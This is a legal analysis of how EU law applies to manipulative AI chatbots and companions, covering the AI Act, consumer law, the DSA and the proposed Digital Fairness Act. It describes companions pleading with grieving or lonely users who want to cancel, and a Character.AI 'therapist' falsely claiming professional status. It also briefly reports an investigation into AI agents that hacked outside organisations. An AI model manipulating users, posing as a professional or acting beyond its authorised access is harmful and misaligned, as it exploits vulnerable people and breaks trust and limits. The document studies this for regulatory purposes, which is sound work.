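Two AI companions that behave identically can therefore have different supervisors. The AI Office supervises a companion that a large AI developer offers on its own model, but a national authority supervises one that a start-up offers on the same model, rented from the developer. The AI Office's exclusive power also doesn't cover deployers unrelated to the developer, so a retailer that uses the developer's chatbot to mislead customers remains under national supervision.

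A national authority that suspects a breach in a system under the AI Office's supervision can ask the Office to assess it. The Office has four months to say whether it will act and, if not, why. It can demand information, inspect business premises in the EU, and order a company to explain its system and keep relevant data. Keeping data could help with personalised chatbots, whose conversations are hard to reconstruct later, but the order comes too late for records the company has already deleted. The Office can use the information it collects this way only for the purposes of the AI Act, so a consumer authority may have to gather its own evidence about the same chatbot.

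| Duty | Who enforces it | Enforcement began | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on manipulation (Article 5) | AI Office or national authority, depending on the system | 2 August 2026 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Telling people they are dealing with an AI (Article 50) | AI Office or national authority, depending on the system | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Systemic-risk duties for models (Article 55) | AI Office | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |

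The Act's bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and its general provisions on penalties since 2 August 2025. The chapter that gives authorities their powers of investigation began to apply only on 2 August 2026, so the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) dates enforcement of the bans from that day.

The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. A companion start-up with a turnover of €1 million could therefore pay at most €70,000 for a banned practice, however badly it harmed its users. An order to withdraw the product may be a greater threat to such a company. The AI Office can also impose periodic payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a company under its supervision fails to comply with an order.

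### Whether an injured person can sue

Anyone can complain to an authority about a suspected breach, and the AI Office has an online tool for complaints about the systems it supervises. A complaint may lead to an investigation, but not to compensation for the person who complains.

She may still be able to go to court. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission considers that the bans have direct effect, so people affected can rely on them in national courts and ask for an injunction. The Court of Justice has not confirmed this. To get damages, she would need another legal basis, such as national liability law or the EU's 2024 directive on defective products. That directive treats software as a product and covers death and medically recognised psychological injury, but not purely financial losses.

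Approved consumer organisations can also enforce the AI Act through collective actions, because Article 110 adds it to the laws that such actions cover. The amendments made this apply from 27 July 2026. An organisation can ask a court to stop a breach and, where the law provides for it, seek redress for the consumers affected. Collective actions would be better suited to a case against a chatbot that hid its artificial nature from a million customers than to one against a chatbot that swayed voters.

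### What the 2026 amendments left alone

The legislators added two bans to Article 5, on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and on those that generate child sexual abuse material, but left the wording of the two bans on manipulation unchanged. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reports that both new bans took effect on 2 December 2026, with the same maximum fines as the older bans.

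The new bans are easier to apply because neither requires an authority to prove significant harm or a distorted decision. A provider breaches them if its system is meant to generate such material, or if such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Foreseeability and safeguards also matter under the manipulation ban, but mostly because of the Commission's non-binding guidelines. The legislators could have written a similar test for AI companions that pressure their users, although manipulation is much harder to recognise from a system's output than an intimate image is.

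### The enforcement record

As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have publicly announced an investigation or a decision under either manipulation ban, and no complaint under them seems to be public. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026) had found no formal enforcement against any banned practice by April. There may be complaints that are not public, because the AI Office treats them as confidential. The Office must publish its decisions on breaches and binding commitments, so any case it has concluded should be public.

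The AI Office's first known actions concerned risks other than manipulation. On 24 August 2026 it sent providers of general-purpose models formal requests for information. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that these covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their Article 55 duties, and the answers may have touched on manipulation. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations.

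Four months is a short time to build a case that needs evidence of distorted decisions and serious harm. Resources are also limited. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. The Commission said in August that effective enforcement would depend on member states properly designating and funding their national authorities. Those authorities are responsible for many of the small companion apps.

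## EU consumer law: unfair practices without proof of intent or loss

The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD)* (2005) prohibits unfair practices even if nobody has lost money and the company meant no harm. Unlike the AI Act's ban on manipulation, consumer law has no threshold of significant harm.

To apply the directive, an authority first checks whether a trader is dealing with a consumer, and then whether the practice is on the blacklist in Annex I. If it is not, the authority must find that the practice is misleading, aggressive or contrary to professional diligence, and that it is likely to change what a consumer decides.

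### Traders, consumers and commercial practices

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive defines a consumer as an individual acting outside their trade, business or profession, and a trader as anyone acting for business purposes or on behalf of someone who is. A commercial practice is "any act, omission, course of conduct or representation" by a trader that is directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. This definition does not require a human author. A company can therefore engage in an unfair practice through chatbot messages that no employee wrote or read.

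The text now in force, last consolidated in May 2022, defines products to include digital services and digital content. It applies before, during and after a transaction, so it covers how a companion app treats its subscribers as well as the advertising that attracted them.

People who use AI for work fall outside the directive. If the assistant in a freelance designer's accounting software pressures her into an upgrade, she has to rely on whatever national rules govern dealings between businesses.

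### The blacklist

Some entries on the EU's blacklist of unfair practices could apply to AI products, such as the bans on false claims that a product can cure an illness and on advertisements that directly urge children to buy. Another entry bars a trader from explicitly telling a consumer that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if she does not buy, which is close to the case of an AI companion that pleads with its user.

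An AI companion that says it will be lonely makes a similar appeal to guilt, but the entry covers only claims that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk. An authority cannot extend the entry to cover the companion's appeal, because the Court of Justice treats the list as exhaustive.

Member states cannot add their own entries either, because the same list applies throughout the EU. A government that wanted to ban AI companions that plead with users outright would need another basis, such as protecting consumers' health and safety, where the directive does not restrict national law.

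### Misleading practices

A practice is misleading if it contains false information, or if its presentation deceives the average consumer even though every statement is correct. The deception must concern a subject on the directive's list, which includes the product's main characteristics, the price, the consumer's rights and the trader's motives. A trader can also mislead by leaving out information the consumer needs for an informed decision, or by failing to reveal a commercial purpose that is not obvious from the context.

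This last rule applies to the assistant that recommends a vacuum cleaner for a hidden commission. Concealing the commission is unlawful if an average buyer would probably have decided differently had they known about it. If the assistant discloses the commission and then dwells on the buyer's allergies, saying only true things about dust, the practice is much harder to call misleading.

The directive also applies to some shopping agents, because even a user who leaves every purchase to an agent decides whether to start using it and whether to continue. If the operator hides that sellers pay to have their products favoured, the omission can distort those decisions.

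Authorities can require a trader to produce evidence that a factual claim is accurate, and can treat the claim as false if the evidence is missing or inadequate. A company that says its vacuum cleaner removes 99% of allergens must be ready to prove it.

It is less clear how these rules apply to a companion chatbot that says it will miss its user. This could be a false statement about the nature of the product, and no company could easily prove it true. But a user who knows she is talking to software and enjoys the fiction has not necessarily been deceived. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), produced by a Sciences Po law clinic with the European consumer organisation BEUC, makes the stronger argument that companies may mislead consumers when they market companions as having human qualities. It cites Character.AI's former slogan, "AI that feels alive".

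### Aggressive practices and undue influence

The rules on aggressive practices cover pressure even when it deceives nobody. They apply to harassment, coercion and undue influence that significantly impair, or are likely to impair, the average consumer's freedom of choice and so lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have made. Undue influence means "exploiting a position of power" over a consumer to apply pressure, even without force or threats, in a way that significantly limits her ability to make an informed decision.

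Suppose a woman has paid for an AI companion for a year. She asks to cancel, and it pleads with her to stay.

The company may have power over her even though she can delete the app at any time, because it stores what she has confided and decides whether the character she is attached to will still exist tomorrow. BEUC describes how such products build attachment by remembering users, mirroring their emotions, appearing human and always being available. This could reasonably count as a position of power after a year, but probably not after a week. The Court of Justice does not appear to have decided whether emotional attachment is enough.

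There must also be pressure. The directive requires authorities to consider the timing, nature and persistence of a practice. One message saying that the companion enjoyed their conversations is hardly pressure, but five increasingly desperate messages after she has asked to cancel could well be. Authorities must also consider any onerous or disproportionate obstacles the trader puts in the way of ending a contract. If she can cancel only by telling the companion, and the companion keeps changing the subject, the conversation becomes such an obstacle.

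Another factor is whether the trader exploits a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgment. This factor does have a mental element, because the trader must be aware of the misfortune. Suppose she told the companion that her husband had died, and it mentions him when she tries to leave. The company's servers store that information, but perhaps no employee has seen it. The directive doesn't settle whether storing the information amounts to awareness. If storage alone doesn't count, companies would benefit from not reading the data their products collect. An authority does not need every factor, so it could rely on persistence and timing instead.

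The case for undue influence is therefore fairly strong when an AI companion repeatedly pleads with a long-standing, paying user who wants to cancel. It is much weaker if the user is new to the app, or if the companion only asks her to stay a little longer one evening.

### Professional diligence

A practice that is neither misleading nor aggressive may still be unfair if it is contrary to professional diligence and likely to materially distort consumers' economic behaviour. Professional diligence is the skill and care that consumers may reasonably expect of a trader, in line with honest market practice or good faith.

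Honest market practice is hard to identify for AI companions, because the industry is young and many products may use the same techniques. Good faith is a better standard, because an unfair practice remains unfair even if every competitor adopts it. Under the directive's preamble, mandatory rules for a sector can also be evidence of what diligence requires there. A consumer authority could therefore use a company's failure to give the notice required by the AI Act as evidence against it. The authority would still have to show that the failure was likely to affect a consumer's decision.

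### A decision she would not otherwise have made

Unless a practice is blacklisted, it is unfair under the directive only if it affects, or is likely to affect, the consumer's decision. The directive defines materially distorting consumers' behaviour as using a practice "to appreciably impair the consumer's ability to make an informed decision", causing the consumer to take "a transactional decision that he would not have taken ...".

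The AI Act uses a similar definition but drops the word "transactional", so it can cover more kinds of decision, such as how to vote. It covers far fewer cases of each kind, however, because it also requires significant harm and, in point (a) of Article 5, the use of certain techniques.

Transactional decisions include decisions not to act, such as not cancelling. The Italian competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, has applied the concept to free chatbots in three cases. According to PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026), the authority regards choosing to use a chatbot as a commercial decision even if the user pays nothing.

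If choosing a free chatbot counts as a transactional decision, then deciding to keep it should too, because the definition expressly covers retaining a product. It is less clear whether staying in a conversation for another ten minutes counts. An authority could argue that each session is a new use of the service and that companies earn money from attention. A company could answer that the user had already chosen the service and was only using it. Until a court decides, a case about a user's decision to cancel the service is safer than one about a decision to end a conversation.

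### Stopping a practice without proof of loss or fault

Article 11 requires member states to let courts or authorities order a trader to stop an unfair practice "even without proof of actual loss or damage or of intention or negligence". They can also prohibit an imminent practice before it begins. Member states must provide a fast procedure, and may let courts or authorities order the trader to publish the decision or a correction.

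This matters for tactics that a system learned by itself. Under the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, a company may fall outside the ban if it took appropriate precautions against serious harm. Under Article 11, a court could order the same company to stop even if the company proved that it never wanted its companion to plead and had tested it thoroughly. The company's care would be relevant only if the case rested on professional diligence.

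Despite Article 11, the trader's state of mind can still matter. Its awareness of a consumer's misfortune can be relevant in assessing pressure, and the directive protects some vulnerable groups only where the trader could foresee the effect on them. An authority must also show that the practice was likely to distort a decision. It may not have to prove that a user lost money by staying subscribed, but it must show that the pleading was likely to keep her subscribed.

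The article that removes the need to prove intent or loss applies to orders against unfair practices. A consumer who wants compensation must still show that the practice harmed her. Since amendments to the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive took effect in 2022, member states have had to give harmed consumers effective remedies, including compensation and, where relevant, a price reduction or an end to the contract. National law sets the fines, but when authorities from several countries take coordinated action, the maximum must be at least 4% of the trader's annual turnover in the countries concerned.

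Persons and organisations with a legitimate interest can act too, and the directive expressly includes competitors. Depending on the country, a company whose companion app lets users leave without pressure could therefore sue a more manipulative rival or complain to an authority.

### Average and vulnerable consumers

Authorities normally judge a practice by reference to the average consumer. This is a legal standard, not a statistical finding, so a survey showing that 30% of users gave in would not decide a case by itself.

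The directive adjusts this standard in two situations, and in both the authority considers the average member of a particular group. The first is when a trader aims a practice at that group. The second is when a practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of an identifiable group who are especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, and the trader could reasonably foresee this.

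Loneliness is not on the list of vulnerabilities, but BEUC argues that many AI companion companies target it, along with the wish to form connections and be heard. The rule on targeted groups seems the better basis for this argument because it does not require any particular weakness. Replika's marketing presents it as a "personal AI friend" that is always there, and an authority could conclude that this marketing is aimed at people who want company. The authority would then consider how the average lonely user responds to pleading. The AI Act's protection for vulnerable people includes no comparable rule.

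Neither adjustment works well if the product creates the weakness. *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* calls such weaknesses "emergent vulnerabilities", which arise through continued interaction and so do not fit fixed legal categories. For example, a confident user may download a companion chatbot out of curiosity and depend on it six months later, even though she belonged to no vulnerable group when the company advertised to her. An authority could treat heavily attached users as a vulnerable group, but it would need data from the company to identify them.

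### Cognitive bias and the Compass Banca ruling

Much manipulation exploits cognitive biases, the predictable errors that even careful people make. The Court of Justice considered how far consumer law accounts for these biases in Compass Banca, a case about loans.

Compass Banca offered borrowers a loan and, at the same time, an optional insurance policy covering risks unrelated to the loan. The Italian authority thought that presenting the contracts together made them look like a single package, and wanted seven days between the two signatures. It found the bank's alternative proposals inadequate and, in November 2019, fined the bank €4.7 million for an aggressive practice (Hinrichs and De Hert, 2025, *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*). On appeal, Italy's Council of State asked the Court of Justice whether the law should still treat the average consumer as the perfectly rational actor of economic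 theory.

The Court ruled on 14 November 2024 that courts may take cognitive biases into account, because the average consumer is only "reasonably" observant. But the mere risk of a bias is not enough. According to *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), a commentary on the ruling, someone must show that, in the specific situation, the practice could affect a reasonably careful person's consent enough to materially distort her behaviour. The commentary describes this as a high bar.

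The ruling does not seem to require proof that a particular customer changed her mind, because the Court referred to the kind of effect a practice can have. A controlled experiment might therefore be enough, but general research on framing, which shows that presentation influences choices, would not be.

The Court also found that offering the two contracts together was not on the blacklist and did not in itself involve pressure, even if it was likely to create a framing bias. The offer could still be misleading if it led borrowers to believe that they could not get the loan without the insurance, and the Italian courts had to decide whether this was the case.

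For AI systems, the Compass Banca ruling is a greater obstacle to cases about subtle design than to cases about pleading. An assistant that always places a commission-paying vacuum cleaner beside a far more expensive one is framing a choice, and after the ruling an authority would have trouble calling that aggressive. A companion that begs its user to stay is applying what people would ordinarily call pressure.

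When the Court considered whether borrowers might be misled, it mentioned that they usually need money, that the contracts were complex and that they had little time to decide. By the same reasoning, an authority could point out that an AI companion pleaded late at night with someone it had been comforting for weeks.

The ruling also prevents an authority from imposing a general cooling-off period on traders in advance. Once the authority has found a particular trader's practice unfair, it can order a cooling-off period if no less restrictive measure would work equally well. It might, for example, order an AI companion company to handle cancellations on an ordinary web page, outside the chat. That would be easier to justify than ordering the company to remove all of the companion's emotional language, which many users pay for.

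Hinrichs and De Hert call the judgment a very cautious adaptation. The Court did not address the view that everybody is vulnerable in some circumstances. Some scholars consider this view particularly important in digital markets, where companies can detect or even create weaknesses. The Court also left national courts broad discretion over what counts as "duly established" distortion, and Hinrichs and De Hert expect those courts to reach different answers.

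### What BEUC found in three companions

The Sciences Po clinic tested Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI over six weeks between December 2025 and January 2026. The testers created a fictional user for each and held unscripted conversations of about 30 minutes. "Mark" wanted a girlfriend-like companion on Replika, "Maya" asked for advice about violence and her mental health on Character.AI, and "Anna" was a minor using My AI.

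Commercial pressure was clearest in Replika. It repeatedly encouraged Mark to subscribe when he signed up, and kept voice messages, selfies and "secret messages" behind a paywall. Prompts to upgrade increased when the conversation was emotionally or sexually intense. Daily rewards in virtual currencies gave him a reason to return. The character's replies did not seem to take account of the prompts that interrupted them, which BEUC interprets as a separation between the companion and the commercial system around it.

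That separation probably would not help the company, since both the character and the prompts are part of its conduct. The upgrade prompts may even be a stronger case of undue influence than the goodbye, because buying a subscription is plainly a transactional decision and the directive makes timing relevant. The test does not show whether the prompts worked. An authority would want to know whether users were more likely to buy at such moments than at others, and whether this was because the intimacy had impaired their judgment. Some may simply have wanted the feature that the prompt offered.

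On Character.AI, a "therapist" character sometimes claimed to be a professional and sometimes denied it, although the website carried disclaimers. The character promised Maya confidentiality despite signs of serious danger. The service also sent her emails and follow-up messages when she was inactive, even though she had disclosed problems that made her vulnerable. My AI was more restrained. It advertised its paid version mainly when Anna tried to use a feature the free version lacked, and did not push the subscription when she seemed vulnerable.

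BEUC links the professional role-play to the blacklisted claim that a product can cure illness. But a character can pose as a therapist without promising a cure, so the ordinary rules on misleading practices fit better. Under those rules, an authority would have to decide whether the average user would be misled despite the disclaimers, and whether the false role was likely to affect that user's decision to use or keep the service.

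The findings cover three products and three invented people. The testers acknowledge that results may vary by version and language, and that chatbots do not answer the same way twice. They also did not test how the chatbots respond when a user says goodbye or cancels, so the findings support a case about upgrade prompts more than one about pleading with users to stay.

BEUC concludes that the UCPD does not cover design practices that are highly effective at manipulating consumers. This seems to understate the directive's scope, because a "course of conduct" can include the design of an app, and the Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive already discusses dark patterns. BEUC is more convincing when it says that the average consumer test fails to capture the imbalance of power between platforms and users.

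### The European cases on AI

The best-documented consumer cases against chatbot companies in the EU come from Italy, and they are about accuracy. In 2025 the Italian authority opened investigations into DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI because it suspected them of failing to warn users clearly about hallucinations, meaning false or invented answers. It treated this as a possible unfair practice under the Italian rules that implement the directive.

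On 30 April 2026, the Italian Competition Authority (2026) announced that it had closed all three cases in return for commitments, without finding an infringement.

| Company | Main concern | What it promised |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Unclear warnings about hallucinations | Permanent warnings in Italian, and investment in reducing hallucinations |
| Mistral | Unclear warnings about hallucinations | Permanent warnings in Italian, and clearer terms of service |
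| Nova AI | Unclear warnings, and confusion about what the service was | Permanent warnings, and an explanation that it only gives access to other companies' chatbots |

The companies paid no fines, but their commitments are binding. PPC Land reports that a company that breaks them risks a reopened case and a fine of between €10,000 and €10 million. DeepSeek must report that it has taken the promised measures, but does not have to show that its chatbot makes fewer mistakes. The lawyers' network GALA notes in *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence* that the DeepSeek decision does not directly bind other providers.

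The cases helped establish that consumer law applies to chatbots. Italy's communications regulator thought the conduct fell under the DSA and declined to give the opinions the competition authority had requested. The competition authority replied that chatbots generate answers instead of retrieving lists of links, and that the DSA preserves consumer law in any case.

All three cases concerned missing or unclear information rather than pressure. The same authority took a similar approach outside AI in June 2026, when it fined the retailer Deghi €2 million over countdown timers that restarted with the same discount whenever they ran out (Italian Competition Authority, 2026). It described the timers as a manipulation technique that pressured consumers by exploiting their fear of scarcity, but in its announcement it objected that Deghi had presented prices and discounts misleadingly.

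Ease of proof probably explains much of this preference. Anyone can see a missing warning or a restarting timer. To prove that a companion exerted undue influence, an investigator would need private conversations and would have to show what the user would have done without the companion's pleading. Where a manipulative practice also involves a lie, it makes sense to pursue the lie. These cases leave open whether the law reaches a companion that manipulates without lying.

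### Where the directive stops

The directive protects consumers' economic interests, so it offers little protection against a chatbot that shifts political views. It could apply indirectly if a company advertises its chatbot as impartial while deliberately biasing its answers, because that misleads customers about what they are buying. An authority could stop the false advertising, but the company could keep biasing the answers if it disclosed that it was doing so.

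Enforcement also varies by country, because the directive lets each member state choose between courts and administrative authorities. The Italian authority could investigate the chatbot companies and negotiate with them itself. In a country that relies on the courts, a consumer organisation or competitor has to find the evidence and pay for a lawsuit. National judges may then disagree about how much pressure or bias an average consumer can withstand.

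Above all, enforcement is slow. The Nova AI investigation took almost eleven months, although it ended in an agreement and concerned little more than labels and descriptions. In Compass Banca, the Court of Justice ruled five years after the fine and sent the dispute back to Italy. A company that offers AI companions can replace its model several times in five years, so the authority would by then be defending a decision about a chatbot that is no longer available.

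## EU rules on manipulative design: the Digital Services Act and the proposed Digital Fairness Act

Under EU consumer law, an authority usually has to show that a practice was likely to change a customer's decision to buy, keep or cancel something. The Digital Services Act (DSA) bans manipulative interfaces without requiring this proof, but only on online platforms, and most chatbots are not platforms. The proposed Digital Fairness Act (DFA) would apply a similar ban to every trader with an online interface.

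### Article 25 and the services it leaves out

Article 25 of the DSA forbids online platforms from running interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially distort or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. This includes decisions other than purchases, such as which account to trust or whether to report a post. An authority does not need to prove intent or harm.

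The DSA places a few duties on every online intermediary, more on services that host users' content, and the most on online platforms. Online platforms store material for their users and spread it to the public at their request, as social networks and marketplaces do. Article 25 applies only to online platforms. Small companies, broadly those with fewer than 50 employees and a turnover of up to €10 million, are normally exempt from it.

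This excludes most AI companions. A companion's pleas to its user are made in private and not published, so the service is probably not a platform, whatever its size. Character.AI is a harder case because its users can publish characters for others to talk to. My AI is part of Snapchat, which is a platform, so Article 25 could cover the way Snapchat presents it. A shop that sells only its own goods is not a platform, so its shopping assistant is outside the ban.

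Article 25 also excludes any practice that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) or the GDPR covers. This keeps authorities from applying two tests to the same conduct, but it removes most familiar dark patterns from the article's scope. Fake countdown timers and obstructed cancellations fall under consumer law, and consent banners that hide the refuse button fall under data protection law. The exclusion seems to apply whenever the other law covers a practice, even if that law would permit it. A platform could therefore defend itself under Article 25 by arguing that its conduct was a commercial practice.

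Article 25 excludes practices covered by consumer law, so any expansion of consumer law also narrows the ban. The Italian competition authority already treats choosing a free chatbot as a commercial decision. If staying on a free service also counts as one, designs that keep people scrolling fall under consumer law and outside Article 25. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue for an ambitious DFA and consider the DSA's scope and enforcement insufficient to prevent the risks of harmful design.

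### X's blue checkmark

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission applied Article 25 against X in its first decision finding a breach of the DSA. When X was still Twitter, it used a blue checkmark for accounts whose owners it had verified. After Twitter became X, anyone could buy the checkmark, and X did not meaningfully check who was behind the account. The Commission found that this deceived users about which accounts were authentic and exposed them to impersonation and other scams. In the Commission's view, the DSA forbids platforms to claim falsely that they have verified their users, although it does not require them to verify anyone.

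The Commission fined X €120 million for this and two other breaches, which concerned its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. X has challenged the decision in the EU's General Court.

Most of the people X misled were readers judging whether an account was genuine, and they were not buying anything. Consumer law fits that kind of judgment poorly, which may explain why the exclusion did not stop the Commission. The checkmark also looked the same to everyone and conveyed something false, so the Commission's decision gives little guidance on a chatbot that manipulates one user with true statements.

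In another DSA case about dark patterns outside the marketplace, the Commission preliminarily found in October 2025 that Facebook and Instagram used confusing and discouraging designs in their tools for reporting illegal content.

### Addictive design as a systemic risk

The Commission has relied mainly on other parts of the DSA to act against addictive design. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks of their services every year and take reasonable measures against those risks, which include serious harm to users' physical and mental well-being.

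An early case concerned TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok withdrew the rewards from the EU, and in August 2024 the Commission made the withdrawal binding. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's main service breached the DSA because of its infinite scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The Commission said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as the time minors spent on the app at night, and that users could easily dismiss its screen-time tools. TikTok can contest these findings before any final decision.

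The Commission opened proceedings over similar concerns about Facebook and Instagram in May 2024. It is also investigating Snapchat. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Digital Fairness Act* that the Snapchat case raises the same question about designs that encourage compulsive use.

In such cases the Commission has to show that the company assessed the risk badly or did too little about it, but does not have to prove that a particular user lost control. A company can therefore breach its duties even if scientists still disagree about how many people its design has harmed. These duties bind only the largest services, so they do not apply to a companion app with a million users.

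### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI had reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function. The duties on systemic risk begin four months after the Commission notifies a company of its designation, so they should apply to ChatGPT from around the end of December 2026.

OpenAI will then have to assess how ChatGPT's design and algorithms could contribute to harm, including harm to fundamental rights, public health, minors and users' well-being. It must reduce the risks it finds, for example by changing the design, and pay for an independent audit every year. Approved researchers can request data to study these risks. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for a breach.

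Article 25, however, does not apply to search engines, so its ban on manipulative interfaces would not cover ChatGPT if it made users feel guilty for leaving. OpenAI would only have to consider such behaviour as a possible risk to well-being. The ban might cover a function that publishes users' material, such as a public gallery of customised chatbots, because that function could itself be a platform.

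The designation is more useful against political influence. Systemic risks include negative effects on public debate and elections, so the Commission could find OpenAI's safeguards inadequate without identifying a voter who had changed her mind. It also would not have to show that she had bought anything or had suffered the significant harm that the AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation requires.

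It is less clear how far the duties extend when ChatGPT is not searching. The DSA defines a search engine by its ability to search, in principle, all websites. OpenAI could argue that a conversation about loneliness is not part of a search engine. The Commission could answer that people type search queries and personal messages into the same box, and that ChatGPT often decides for itself whether to search.

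### The proposal to replace the consumer directive

The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would repeal the UCPD, keep the substance of its rules and add a chapter on digital fairness. As a regulation, it would apply directly throughout the EU, replacing 27 sets of national rules. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must still agree on a text, and they may amend or drop any provision. The rules would apply 12 months after the regulation enters into force.

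The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains that, under Article 5(4)(c), a breach of any duty in the new chapter would be unfair in itself. An authority would not also have to show that the trader lacked professional diligence and was likely to change consumers' decisions, unless the duty had a similar test of its own.

### Staying with a service, and being vulnerable

Article 3(3) would count continued use of a service as a transactional decision, so an authority would no longer have to argue that it is one in a case against a free AI companion. The wording should also cover a user who stays in a conversation for another ten minutes. The authority would still have to show that the companion's pleading was likely to keep users who would otherwise have left.

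Article 5(3) would replace infirmity with disability in the test for vulnerable consumers and add "any specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment. Sibony and colleagues consider this important because it recognises that vulnerability can result from personal circumstances. An authority could bring a recently widowed user within the test without showing that she is old or credulous.

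But it would have to prove that her circumstances were grave enough, and ordinary loneliness might not be. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), objects that being vulnerable would no longer suffice, and points out that exhaustion, money worries or loneliness can change how a person responds to commercial pressure. Companies can infer such weaknesses from behaviour, the article adds.

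### Manipulative interfaces and the blacklist

Article 10 would forbid traders from running online interfaces in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording is close to that of Article 25 of the DSA, but the ban would cover every trader with an online interface. Private conversations would no longer exempt an AI companion, as they can under Article 25.

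An authority relying on Article 10 would not have to fit the companion's conduct into the existing categories of misleading and aggressive practices, so it would not need to decide, for example, whether emotional attachment gives a company a position of power over its user. It might still have to connect the manipulation to an economic decision, because the phrase "otherwise materially distort" implies that manipulation is one way of distorting economic behaviour. The authority should be able to do this for a companion, since continued use counts as a transactional decision, but this requirement would probably exclude a chatbot that only shifts political views.

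It is also unclear whether a chatbot's replies are part of an interface. The DSA defines the term to include any software, so a chatbot would qualify if the DFA used the same definition. A company could still argue that Article 10 is about buttons and menus, and that the sentences its model writes are content. This argument is unconvincing where the conversation replaces a menu. If a user can cancel only by telling the chatbot, its replies are part of how the company operates its cancellation process.

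The proposal also adds ten deceptive designs to the blacklist. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, they include fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways of refusing and repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions. Stanciuc also mentions pre-ticked extras and false claims of low stock.

If a user tells her AI companion that she wants to cancel and it asks her five times to reconsider, the entry on repeated attempts might well apply. The authority would need the conversation but no evidence of how she or an average user responded, so the case would be much easier than one about undue influence. The list would probably not cover a single plea, however manipulative.

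According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission's power to extend the list by itself is likely to raise the familiar question of which elements of a law are essential, since legislators may not delegate those. Sibony and colleagues welcome this power but want it to cover the whole blacklist, including unfair practices offline.

If the DFA became law, Article 25 of the DSA might apply to even fewer practices. Under the proposal, references to the UCPD would become references to the new regulation. Article 25 would therefore exclude practices that the DFA covers, including manipulative designs that keep people on a platform. Users would lose little protection, but platforms could dispute which law applied and which authority was in charge. Domínguez de Olazábal calls on the legislators to clarify how the two laws relate.

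### Personalised prices and advertising

Article 13 would ban some personalised prices based on profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. The ban would apply where the pricing was reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knew "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer was a minor or vulnerable. An authority would have to prove that the trader knew this, although EU consumer law generally does not require proof of knowledge, and traders would have no duty to collect more data to find out who was vulnerable. The authority would not have to show that the trader had hidden the personalisation, or that the buyer would otherwise have refused the price.

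Suppose a woman tells an AI shopping assistant that she has just lost her job and urgently needs a fridge, and the assistant quotes her a higher price. This might breach Article 13 if what the assistant has recorded counts as the company's knowledge. The ban would probably not apply if the assistant charged more to everyone it expected not to compare prices, since careless shopping does not make someone vulnerable.

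Article 12 would bar traders from using profiling to target advertising at people they know with reasonable certainty to be minors. It would also bar them from targeting advertising at anyone using profiling based on sensitive data, such as health information. If an AI companion inferred from a user's messages that she was depressed, the company therefore probably could not use that inference to choose her advertisements. In its impact assessment, the Commission had favoured a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that Article 12 does not include it.

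### Addictive features and the off switch

According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), the DFA proposal and the proposed KIDS Act, which concerns children online, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Article 17 of the DFA would cover features that companies design to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably foresee encouraging it. Domínguez de Olazábal lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions. The Chinese news report *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (东方财富网, 2026) drew on press accounts of a draft that covered AI systems that prolong conversations by simulating a personal relationship. Such a provision would closely fit AI companions.

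Companies could keep these features but would have to let users switch them off. An authority would have to prove that a feature foreseeably encouraged compulsive or excessive use and that the switch was missing or inadequate. The authority would not have to show that the feature had deceived or harmed anyone, or was likely to have changed a decision.

It is less clear what the switch should turn off in an AI companion. A video service still works without autoplay, but a companion that no longer simulates a relationship may not be a companion. A company could try to keep the character's warmth and turn off tactics that mainly prolong use, such as pleading at the end of a conversation or writing to users who have gone quiet. Article 29, which bans conduct that undermines compliance with the new chapter, should prevent the companion from persuading users not to use the switch.

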